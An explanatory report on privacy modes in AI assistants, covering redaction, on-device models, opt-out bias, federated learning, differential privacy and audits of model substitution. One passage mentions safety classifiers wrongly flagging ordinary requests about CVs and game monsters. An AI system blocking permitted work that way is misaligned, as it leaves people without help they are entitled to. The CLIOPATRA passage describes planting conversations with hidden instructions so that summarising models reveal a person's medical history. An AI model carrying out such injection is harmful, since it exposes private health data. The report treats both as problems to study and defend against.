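A filter that removes all medical information would protect Anna's privacy but also remove the details needed to answer her question well. The phone could send a vaguer description, such as "a condition that makes ibuprofen unsafe", but writing that description would require already having the answer.

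Removing the name doesn't make the request anonymous if Anna is signed in, because the provider can see which account sent it. The app also needs an anonymous connection, like the one Meta uses for Private Processing.

Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, measured how much redaction lowers the quality of a model's answers. They collected 901 real ChatGPT requests containing personal details, mostly about job applications, finances and emails, and ran the main comparison on 237 of them. They used an automatic judge to measure how often a new answer was at least as good as the original. GPT-4o-mini's answers met that standard 88.2% of the time with the full requests and 77.2% of the time after simple redaction.

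PAPILLON, the system they built, does better by having the local model ask for help:

1. The local model reads the full request and writes a new prompt that leaves out the personal details.
2. The remote model answers the new prompt.
3. The local model combines that answer with the original request and writes the final reply.

With a local model of 8 billion parameters, PAPILLON reached 85.5% quality but leaked an average of 7.5% of the personal details in a request to the remote model. The same local model scored 81.5% by itself, with nothing sent off the device, so the remote model added only four percentage points. Many of these requests would have been better handled entirely on the device.

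Smaller local models did much worse. The 3-billion-parameter model had 60.9% quality and 24.9% leakage, and the 1-billion-parameter model had 58.0% and 39.3%. All these models date from 2024. A current phone model trained for redaction might do far better, since *Mobile AI Factory* found that small models can excel at narrow tasks of this kind. The test also focused on obvious details such as names and companies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions and other private facts, which matter most to Anna, are harder to extract.

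The local model's rewriting can fail in other ways. Given a request to rewrite an email, PAPILLON once sent the remote model a question about cheap transport instead. Given a request to paraphrase a text message about a named customer's clothes, it sent "paraphrase the message about a customer's attire" without including the message. Placeholders work better for tasks like this. The phone can replace the name with "[customer]", send the rest of the text, and put the name back in the result.

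Anna's phone could instead send a general question: "Which conditions and medicines make two weeks of daily ibuprofen dangerous? Give the names of common drugs." The remote model returns a list, and the phone checks it against the clinic's letter. The provider learns only that somebody is interested in ibuprofen. This works when a list can cover the risks, but it works badly when the answer depends on how several facts combine, such as the dose of one drug and the results of a recent blood test. In that case, Anna is better off sending the complete question to a TEE than an incomplete one to an ordinary server.

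Whichever method the app uses, it should show the person the exact text before sending it. They may notice a detail that the local model missed, or one that it shouldn't have removed.

### Who can use a local model

On-device inference offers the strongest privacy most people can get from an assistant, but whether they can use it depends on their phone. Apple's 3-billion-parameter model needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro. Among the iPhones on sale in June 2026, only the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max could run the 20-billion-parameter model. The standard iPhone 17, then less than a year old, has too little memory.

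In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17*, a developer reports running the same 50 tasks in the same app on two phones with a test version of iOS 27. The iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49 and the iPhone 16 completed 30. An Apple employee confirmed that the phones use different models. This was one developer's test of one app. The owner of the iPhone 16 would have had no way to tell that the model was why more tasks failed.

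Android has a similar divide. Some version of Gemini Nano is available on more than 140 million devices, but Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reported in August that only seven phone models officially supported Gemini Nano 4. Google's most advanced set of features, Gemini Intelligence, requires at least 12 GB of memory.

Access also depends on language and location. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) lists 16 languages for Apple Intelligence, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, launched in English in September, and Apple (2026) added more languages on 26 October. Apple also said in June that the assistant would not initially be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU, or on any device in China. Someone who speaks only Swahili or Bengali can't use it in their own language, even on a new phone.

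Part of this difference is unavoidable because the provider can't add 12 GB of memory to an old phone, but it can offer a strong private mode besides on-device inference. People with other iPhones can still use many of the advanced features through Private Cloud Compute, though more slowly, according to Gadget Hacks' *Apple Intelligence iPhone 17 Pro Requirement Splits iOS 27 AI Tiers*. Apple can't read those requests, so this is a reasonable substitute for most of these people, but not for someone who wants nothing to leave the phone. For that person, the provider could offer a smaller model that handles a few tasks well, or let the phone use a model on their home computer.

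A provider should test safety separately in each language before offering the local model in it. If the model works in a language but the safety classifier doesn't, the provider should fix the classifier first. Until then, people who speak that language need a private server with safety protection that works in it.

### Telling people when the phone isn't enough

A local model that gives a weak answer without warning is worse than one that admits its limits, because the person won't look elsewhere. But if a warning appears under every answer, people will soon stop reading it. The following rules keep warnings rare and useful:

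- Use measured failures to decide when to warn. If testers found that the model often misses drug interactions, the app should warn on every question about combining medicines, however confident the answer sounds.
- Put the warning before the answer, and name the weakness. "This phone's model often misses drug interactions" is more useful than "AI can make mistakes".
- Give people something to do next. For Anna, the app could offer to send the question to a protected server, show her the text it would send, or suggest that she call a pharmacist, who needs no data from her phone at all.
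- Let a refusal stand. If someone has chosen never to send anything, the app shouldn't ask again with every hard question. It can give the limited answer and leave a small button for changing the setting.
- Report missing material. If a hospital record was too long for the model, the app should state which pages it left out.
- Don't leave emergencies to the small model. When the classifier detects signs of an overdose or suicidal thoughts, the phone should immediately show instructions that experts wrote in advance, with the local emergency number and a crisis line. The text takes up almost no space, and it works without an internet connection.

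## Improving the model without the data of those who refuse

When some people keep their conversations on their phones or opt out of training, a company with hundreds of millions of users will still have plenty of text to train on. But the people who wrote that text may no longer be representative of the company's users as a whole.

### How refusal skews the data

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant. Group A has 900 of them, and 60% allow training on their data. Group B has 100, and only 20% allow it. The provider gets data from 540 people in group A and 20 in group B, so group B makes up 10% of the users but 3.6% of those who contribute data.

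The provider can restore B's share by counting each of its examples three times. B then counts as 60 people out of 600, which is 10% again. But repeating an example adds no new information. The loss shows up in the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the data from 560 people is worth as much as equally weighted data from 600² ÷ (540 × 1² + 20 × 3²) = 500 people, or about 893 effective examples per 1,000.

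That loss is small on average across everyone, but it may be larger for group B. The provider still has 20 people from that group to learn from instead of 100, whatever weight it gives them.

Weighting also works only if the people in B who allow training resemble those who refuse. Suppose half of B has a stigmatised illness, and 5 of those 50 people allow training, compared with 15 of the other 50. If nobody in A has the illness, 5% of all users have it, but they supply only 2.5% of the weighted data. To correct this, the provider would have to know who has the illness, which those people didn't want to share. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023), which deals with prediction models that ask for optional personal details, suggests reweighting by comparing how common each group is among current users and in an earlier dataset, but calls this an open problem.

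### What is known about who refuses

The best evidence comes from health records. People in England can stop the National Health Service (NHS) from using their records for research and planning without affecting their own care. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) examines opt-outs in 2021, when the government planned a central database of family doctors' records and campaigners urged people to refuse. In about a month, 1.3 million more people opted out, raising the share of patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%.

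Women refused more often than men (5.5% compared with 4.4%), and people in their thirties more often than any other age group. The rate was 11.4% in Oldham and 2.3% in Doncaster, with no clear link to poverty. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) reports earlier figures by ethnicity, with 4.61% of Black outpatients having opted out, compared with 2.87% of white and 1.91% of Asian outpatients.

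Removing 4.61% of Black patients and 2.87% of white patients skews the data only slightly, lowering the ratio of Black to white patients by less than 2%. The skew could become serious where nearly half of users refuse, as they do on some large platforms.

Researchers also can't use the remaining records to measure how much refusal has distorted them. Tazare and colleagues give the example of anxiety and a rare cancer unrelated to it. If people with either condition are more likely to opt out, the remaining records can show a link between the two that doesn't exist. An AI provider that studies only the chats it is allowed to use could draw similarly false conclusions about what its users need.

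Much less is known about chatbot users. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed people who use chatbots for emotional support. It found that 14% of those asked about the training opt-out had used it for such conversations, while 46% of those asked about deleting a conversation had deleted one. Many people may allow training only because they don't know about it. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) reports that most of the 1,944 Americans surveyed didn't know that chatbots usually train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in that result.

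OpenAI's research on what people do with ChatGPT leaves out everyone who refused training. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million messages for *How People Use ChatGPT* and found that only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. If people who discuss these subjects refuse training more often, the true share is higher. The sample also excluded deleted conversations, which probably include many of the most private ones. Leaving out people who refused respects their choice, but OpenAI could still publish how many users refuse in each country and age band, because counting them doesn't require reading any messages.

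Workplace conversations are also missing from the training data, because OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. One administrator's decision can therefore exclude thousands of people who never made a choice themselves. Something similar may have happened in the NHS, where Piel and colleagues found a few practices with opt-out rates above 90% and doubted that every patient had asked to opt out.

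### Whether models serve them worse

No published study seems to have compared how well a chatbot answers people who refuse training on their data and people who allow it. The closest evidence on how collective refusal affects a language model concerns websites. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without text from sites that had asked AI companies not to collect it. Leaving out this text barely affected the models' general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers made them worse at specialised subjects such as biomedical research. Many sites repeat general knowledge, so others can replace the ones that refuse, but specialised knowledge has fewer sources.

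Chats probably follow the same pattern. If only forty users write about dialysis in a particular dialect and thirty of them refuse to share their chats, the provider might not notice that its model misunderstands the group.

Refusal can also harm people more directly if a system treats it as information about them. *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) used artificial data to show that ordinary prediction models can penalise people for leaving an optional question blank, because the models learn what a blank usually indicates. A chatbot provider can prevent this by keeping privacy settings out of the prompt and any system that ranks or scores users.

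### Getting examples another way

Providers can pay people for their conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users through a survey company and paid each $5 to donate their conversations, with a few dollars more for a survey and other files. It collected 138,231 conversations, so the $5 payments came to about one cent per conversation. A provider could recruit more people from group B this way and ask separately about each use of their data.

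A paid panel can't represent people who wouldn't share their chats at any price, and a $5 payment appeals most to people who need the money. The panel works better if members can write new conversations instead of sharing real ones. Someone with kidney disease could describe the questions that patients ask without revealing their own medical history.

Targeted tests need no data from users. A provider could ask kidney nurses to write questions that their patients commonly ask, test the model on them, and train it on corrected answers to those it gets wrong. Even a small set can reveal a common fault. If the model gets 5% of such questions dangerously wrong, testing it on 59 independent questions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

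Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, can turn a few good examples into thousands. But these examples may only reflect the model's existing assumptions about what users ask. If the model lacks the information that dialysis patients have to limit how much they drink, its invented patients won't ask about thirst. The provider should start from sources outside the model, such as patient leaflets and questions from nurses, and have specialists check a sample of the generated questions. It shouldn't treat success on synthetic questions as proof that the model serves real patients well.

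### Finding faults without reading the chats

Engineers also use conversations to find out why a service has gone wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine change it reached 16% in the worst hour. The second could put Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. The third sometimes made the system drop the most likely next token.

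Anthropic's privacy rules made the bugs harder to find. Engineers have limited access to people's conversations, especially ones that nobody has reported, so they couldn't easily examine the answers that users were complaining about. But Anthropic said a more basic cause was that it had relied too heavily on tests too noisy to show the damage. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its scores on those tests hardly changed.

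Anthropic therefore promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the servers that people use, and better tools for investigating users' reports, none of which required giving engineers more access to chats. A provider should also send the same test questions to every group of servers and compare the answers, because 100 questions sent at random have a 45% chance of missing a bug that affects 0.8% of requests.

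Tests still can't replace user complaints. InfoQ (2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's coding assistant introduced three faults that made it worse, and that neither the company's internal tests nor its staff's own use of the product caught any of them. A button for reporting a single answer is especially important in a private mode, where engineers can see least.

### Summarising many chats at once

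A provider can also have software read conversations and show staff only general patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this:

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
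5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify someone.

Clio matched the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on about 19,500 invented conversations. Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49. Anthropic also used it to find cases where its safety classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

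Clio doesn't require permission to train on the conversations it analyses. Tamkin and colleagues ran it on a million consumer conversations when Anthropic didn't train on such conversations by default. A provider could use the same approach to learn what people who refuse training struggle with, but it should ask them for separate permission. It should also keep safety investigations apart from this analysis, because when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

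Two gaps remain. Clio leaves out customers with zero data retention, and it can't reveal a rare problem, because it discards small groups.

The minimum group size can also fail to protect people. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). Suppose the system discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and an attacker knows that Anna is 58 and has swollen ankles. The attacker submits 49 conversations that mention a 58-year-old woman with swollen ankles, each containing hidden instructions to the models that write the summaries. If Anna's real conversation joins them, the group reaches 50, and the published description may name her disease.

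The researchers tested this attack on invented medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the chats, and were almost never wrong when they did. The attack worked on fewer chats when the system analysed 100,000 conversations at once. They didn't test it on Anthropic's live system.

In August 2026 Anthropic began letting outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reported that in an audit, hired attackers were "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker who knows a study is coming and plants conversations for it. One of them works at Google, which has developed a competing system, but their criticism doesn't depend on that system being better. Clio's protection relies on several models working correctly, and an attacker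 can write text designed to make them fail.

### Training on people's own devices

Federated learning lets a provider train a model without collecting the text. The standard method, federated averaging, which researchers at Google introduced in 2016, works in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to a random selection of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy briefly on the text stored there, which changes the parameters slightly.
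3. The phone sends back the changes (the update), but not the text.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to phones with more examples, and applies the result to the model.
5. It repeats the process with other phones, often for hundreds of rounds or more.

Suppose three phones have 100, 300 and 600 examples and change one parameter by +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05. The average change, weighted by number of examples, is 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05, or +0.02. If the parameter was 1.00, every phone receives 1.02 in the next round.

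As with on-device inference, the provider holds no central store of conversations. But an update can reveal what someone wrote, because the phone calculated it from their text. In many language models, some parameters belong to a single word and change only if that word appears, so an update that changes the parameters for "dialysis" shows that the person used the word. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed whole images and pieces of text from the calculations that make up such updates.

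Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. The server sees only scrambled updates, but the random numbers cancel out when it adds the updates together. The finished model may still have memorised an unusual sentence from one phone, and neither federated averaging nor secure aggregation prevents that.

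The best-known language models trained with federated learning are small. Xu and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google used it for more than twenty models in its Gboard keyboard, including those that suggest the next word. The large models behind chatbots need more memory than a phone has just to answer a question, and training them takes several times as much. Federated learning is therefore more useful for a phone's own small model, or for a small add-on to it.

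Federated learning is also still training, so someone who has turned training off has refused it too. A provider shouldn't switch it on for them on the grounds that "your data never leaves your phone", but it can explain the difference and ask. Some people who worry about a central store of chats may agree, which would reduce the skew in the data. Federated learning will still miss people without a recent phone or Wi-Fi, because it needs recent phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi.

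### A limit on what one person's data can change

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a result can reveal about any one person, whoever is looking and whatever else they know. It applies to a randomised procedure M, such as publishing a count or training a model. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

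Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and smaller values protect people more. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's chats are in the data. Ignoring δ, seeing the result can raise that estimate to at most 51% if ε is 0.04, and to at most 88% if ε is 2. If ε is 8, the maximum is 99.97%, so the guarantee is very weak.

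The simplest way to achieve DP is to add random noise. For example, a provider can publish the number of conversations that mention kidney disease with an ε of 0.04 by adding or subtracting a random amount that averages about 25. This barely changes a count of 20,000 but makes a count of 10 meaningless.

Like Clio, *Urania* (2025) summarises chatbot conversations, but it uses such methods to give a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on a language model following instructions. Planting 49 conversations beside Anna's would reveal little about hers, because the published result must be almost as likely without it. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and measured 21 features of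 each request, such as whether the person wanted to remove someone from a picture, without looking at any prompt or image. The total ε was at most 0.04.

This shows that differential privacy can support useful research on common behaviour with very little risk to anyone. But the guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so it is weaker for someone with a hundred conversations. The researchers also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, so the results leave out rare needs.

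### Training with differential privacy

To train a model, software repeatedly calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter to make the model's errors smaller. An unusual example can produce a very large gradient and leave its mark on the model. DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, limits that influence in each step:

1. Select a random batch of examples.
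2. Calculate the gradient g for each example separately.
3. Clip it. If the gradient's length is greater than a limit C, shrink it to C by multiplying it by C ÷ length. With a limit of 1, gradients of length 0.5, 1 and 4 become 0.5, 1 and 1.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to each parameter's total.
5. Divide by the batch size B and use the result to update the model.

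Clipping ensures that no example changes the total by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. After the division in the last step, the noise in each parameter's average is σ × C ÷ B, so it shrinks as the batch grows. A larger batch needs a somewhat larger σ for the same ε, because each example is used more often, but the noise in the average usually still falls.

*VaultGemma* (2025) shows how large the batches have to be. Google trained this 1-billion-parameter model with DP from the start, using a σ of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. Across all the parameters, the noise added to each batch's average gradient has a length of about 0.04 × C, while the average gradient itself can be as long as C. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, the noise would have a length of about 19 × C and would obscure the gradient.

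Training with differential privacy takes much more computing. For each of VaultGemma's 100,000 updates, 2,048 chips processed 64 rounds of examples. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, roughly four times the size of its dataset, compared with 2 trillion for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. To make such large batches practical, Google limited each sequence to 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many conversations.

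### What VaultGemma gained and lost

VaultGemma's guarantee is an ε of at most 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion. When Google prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data, it didn't reproduce the continuation of any of them, while all the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some.

Its answers are much worse than those of a current model of its size, and closer to those of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

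| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

DP doesn't explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older training recipe from Gemma 2. But the large difference in trivia fits DP, which limits what a model can learn from a small number of sequences. A rare fact may appear in only a few, while a model can learn grammar from millions.

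Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models state false facts in place of those they failed to learn, rather than simply leaving them out. When VaultGemma, a privately pretrained model, wrote articles on scientific topics, an automatic checker judged 39.5% of its claims correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2, released before those topics had Wikipedia articles, scored 39.1%. The researchers still used VaultGemma as their example of a privately pretrained model a year after its release, and no stronger successor seems to have replaced it.

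They also trained a small model on invented facts, such as the capital of a country that doesn't exist. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it didn't learn facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. The experiment was tiny, so these thresholds won't apply directly to a commercial model, but the result is still worrying for medical advice. The warning that ibuprofen can harm damaged kidneys appears in many sources, so a private model could probably learn it. It might not learn a warning about a rare enzyme disorder.

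A provider can avoid much of this loss by using DP only when training on people's chats. Ramesh and colleagues further trained an ordinary model with DP and found no significant loss of what it had already learned, though it learned new facts less well. A provider's model can therefore get its medical knowledge from textbooks and public websites, then learn from chats how people phrase their questions. *VaultGemma* warns that this approach leaves the original training data unprotected, which is a good reason to filter private information out of that data first.

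The unit of protection also has to change for chats. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but one person's chats may fill hundreds of sequences. A chatbot provider should group each user's text and limit its combined influence on the model, so that the guarantee covers the person. This usually requires more noise or more users.

### Whether small groups pay more

In 2019 Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples and for those the model already served badly. Clipping is part of the reason. Suppose the model handles group A well and group B badly, so A's gradients have length 1 and B's have length 4. Clipping at a limit of 1 leaves A's gradients unchanged but shortens B's by three quarters. The noise then hides more of B's remaining signal than of A's, because B has fewer examples to average.

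Later studies found that differential privacy (DP) doesn't always widen the gaps between groups. *The impact of differential privacy on group disparity mitigation* (Hansen et al., 2024) also found that DP widened the gaps under standard training, but it narrowed them when models were trained to do well on the worst-served group. *An empirical analysis of fairness notions under differential privacy* (de Oliveira et al.) found that the gaps more often shrank or hardly changed when the model design suited private training. These studies used models that sort examples into categories, so they don't establish what happens in a chatbot. A provider has to measure the effect for each group in its own model.

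Weighting also conflicts with DP. If the provider counts each example from group B three times after clipping, one person in B can move the total three times as far. With the same noise, that person's ε is roughly three times as high. The provider can add more noise for everyone, accept weaker privacy for B, or use less weighting. If people in B refused because they had more to fear from disclosure, weaker privacy is the worst of these choices. The provider can avoid the conflict by finding more volunteers in B or having experts write examples.

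### When a group refuses together

Under differential privacy with a small ε for each person, training is almost equally likely to produce any given model whether or not Anna shares her data. Her refusal therefore can't noticeably change the answers that she or anyone else gets.

The promise weakens when people refuse together. If k people leave the data, the limit on the change in probabilities becomes e^(k × ε), and δ grows too. With an ε of 0.1, the limits are:

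| People who refuse | Largest change in the probability of any result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 2.7 times |
| 50 | 148 times |
| 100 | 22,000 times |

A limit of 22,000 is so loose that differential privacy no longer prevents the model from getting worse when 100 people leave, though it won't necessarily get worse. Nobody will notice if those 100 are scattered among millions of similar users, but if they are nearly everyone who writes to the assistant in a particular language, later models may work badly in that language. This can happen even though each person was right that their own choice made no difference.

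Providers should accurately describe the benefit of sharing data when they ask for it. OpenAI tells users that allowing training helps its models become "better at solving your specific problems". One person's chats are very unlikely to do that. A more accurate description would be: "Your choice won't noticeably change your own answers. If many people with similar needs take part, future models may serve all of you better."

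Collective refusal, like the free-rider argument, doesn't justify pressuring the group or giving its members worse service. The provider can count the people who allow training on their chats, by language and country, without reading the chats. When the number for a language falls too low, the provider should pay for panels, experts and test questions in that language. This costs more than using existing chats, but the provider can spread the cost over all its customers.

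## Testing whether private modes are as good and as safe

A provider can make all of these repairs and still not know whether its private mode is as good as its default mode. No published study appears to have compared the two modes in a commercial assistant for both helpfulness and safety. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) came close in *FORGETMENOT*, where they tested five assistants with memory fully on, partly on and deleted, but they measured what the assistants remembered, not the quality of their answers. A proper comparison could check claims such as Anthropic's statement that its safeguards for businesses don't change the model's behaviour.

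The provider or an outside auditor can compare private modes with those that share data. They list the modes, check that each uses the same model, compare the answers, test the cases where the modes are most likely to differ, and keep monitoring the modes after release.

### Listing the modes and holding the rest equal

Seven data permissions, each allowed or refused, make 128 combinations. Some are impossible, but too many remain to test in full. The tester can run the complete comparison on the modes that the product offers by name, such as temporary chat, and on each case where the user refuses only one permission. A quick check is enough for the rest, because most faults probably involve one permission or a clash between two. If the seven permissions were independent, six well-chosen combinations would cover every way of setting any two of them.

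The tester then writes down everything that refusal gives the provider no reason to change.

| What should be equal | How a difference can creep in |
|---|---|
| Model version | The private mode misses an update, or uses a smaller model at busy times |
| Reasoning effort | The model gets less time to work on hard questions |
| System prompt | An instruction meant for one mode reaches only the other |
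| Safety filters | One mode has an older or stricter version |
| Tools | Creating files or searching the web works in only one mode |
| Usage limits | People run out of messages sooner, or long chats lose their beginnings |
| Speed | The private mode has too few servers |

Small differences in settings or instructions can make one mode worse even when both use the same model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains two of the three faults that made the company's coding assistant worse in spring 2026. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays, then reversed the change a month later after users complained that the product seemed less intelligent. In April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3%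 drop for two models. If a provider made a change like this only in the private mode, it could truthfully say that both modes used the same model even though the private mode gave worse answers.

Sometimes the system prompt has to be different in private mode, for instance to tell the model that it can't save the chat. The provider should record each line that differs and test what happens without it.

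### Checking that the same model answers

A provider can look up which model each mode uses. An outside auditor usually has to work it out from the answers, which is harder than it sounds because a model gives different answers to the same question. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared many answers at once. Applied to two modes, their test works like this:

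1. Send the same 25 prompts to both modes, about ten times each.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token.
3. Average this count for pairs of answers from the default mode, for pairs from the private mode, and for pairs with one answer from each.
4. Add the two averages within a mode and subtract twice the average between modes. The result is the distance between the modes.
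5. Shuffle the labels "default" and "private" among the answers to each prompt, calculate the distance again, and repeat this 1,000 times.

Suppose two default answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two private answers also match at 20, and a default and a private answer match at 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If the modes use the same model, the default and private labels are interchangeable, so shuffling them should often produce a distance of 6 or more. If only 8 of the 1,000 shuffles do, the p-value is 0.008, which is good evidence that the modes differ.

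With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77% of compressed or watermarked versions of a model. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers send requests to a model) where nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11, some of which differed from Meta's published model as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. These results are dated, since the models are old and the companies may have changed their systems.

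In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on medical exam questions through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. Harmful answers became more common in some tests and less common in others. Resellers have a stronger motive to cheat than a large provider does, but the drop in medical scores shows how much an undisclosed change could harm someone asking about ibuprofen.

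The cheapest recent test has a model choose a letter, number or colour. Each model picks certain options more often than others. Suppose the default mode picks the number 7 in 40 of 50 attempts and the private mode picks it in 25. If both used the same model, a gap that large would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 tests. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined five such questions, asking each one 50 times, for less than five cents per audit. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

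A flag doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but added a neutral system prompt or shortened the maximum answer, the test often raised a false alarm for some models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that different serving software can also trigger the older test, and that it often missed compression in small models. Memories in the prompt could have the same effect as a new system prompt, so the auditor should compare the private mode with a new default account that has no memories. First comparing two new default accounts with each other shows how often the test raises a false alarm.

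The auditor should also repeat the test at busy hours, in case the private mode sometimes switches to a smaller model. In simulations where a substitute model gave half the answers, Miao and colleagues estimated the substitute's share from 250 answers with a typical error of about 6 percentage points.

The auditor can skip this step for a model that runs on a phone, because that model is already known to be different. Comparing the answers then matters even more.

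### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The tester needs three kinds of account: a default account with several weeks of invented history, a new default account with no history, and an account in private mode. PS-Bench used a similar design, comparing answers to the same requests with and without memory.

The gap between the two default accounts shows how much history contributes. Any gap between the new default account and the private one comes from something else the provider changed for people who refuse data sharing, and it should be close to zero.

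Testers should open a new account rather than delete the memories from an old one. Jarin and colleagues found that all five assistants still revealed some information after deletion, including details about health and self-harm. Testers can also use their method to check whether a provider respects a user's refusal. Jarin and colleagues gave invented users unusual personal details that a model would be very unlikely to guess. If one of these details appears in a chat where the user has refused memory, the provider is using data it promised not to use, even if the answer is good.

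Testers should run their tests in the app that people use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and through the closest matching APIs. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs on average, and changing the API's system prompt and other settings didn't reliably close the gap. If a tester compared the default mode in the app with an API version of the private mode, the API's higher accuracy could hide a real loss in the private mode. When testing a copy of the chatbot is the only practical option, *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends at least a small manual check that the copy behaves like the real product.

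Wang and colleagues' method would suit a comparison of modes. They used accounts on the same subscription plan, opened a new browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each prompt, and turned off web search where they could. They submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other and repeated every prompt five times. To stay within the providers' limits, they sent no more than 150 prompts in three hours. At that rate, sending 1,580 prompts in each of two modes would take about 63 hours.

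Testing with single prompts would underrate a private mode that asks questions to make up for missing memory. In the ibuprofen test, the assistant should be able to ask about kidney disease and get the scripted reply "yes" before evaluators judge its advice. They should also count the questions, since an assistant that asks ten before every answer is less helpful.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean parity

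A provider can't conclude that its private mode is as good as the default just because a test finds no significant difference, since the test may be too small to rule out a serious loss. Suppose a tester sends 200 prompts to each mode, and the default mode succeeds on 90% and the private mode on 86%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from the private mode being 10 points worse to 2 points better.

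A non-inferiority test requires the provider to show that the private mode is not meaningfully worse than the default. Before collecting data, the provider declares a margin, which is the largest loss it would still accept as parity. It then calculates the 95% interval for the private mode's result minus the default mode's. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that the private mode passes only if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −1.7 to +0.7 passes and one from −10 to +2 fails, although neither shows a significant difference. An interval from −0.8 to −0.2 shows a significant loss but still passes, because the whole interval is above −2.

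The margin should depend on how much harm a failure could cause. A margin of two percentage points allows 20 extra failures in every 1,000 prompts, which may be tolerable for film suggestions but not for advice about medicines.

The number of prompts, n, follows from the margin, m:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × V ÷ m²

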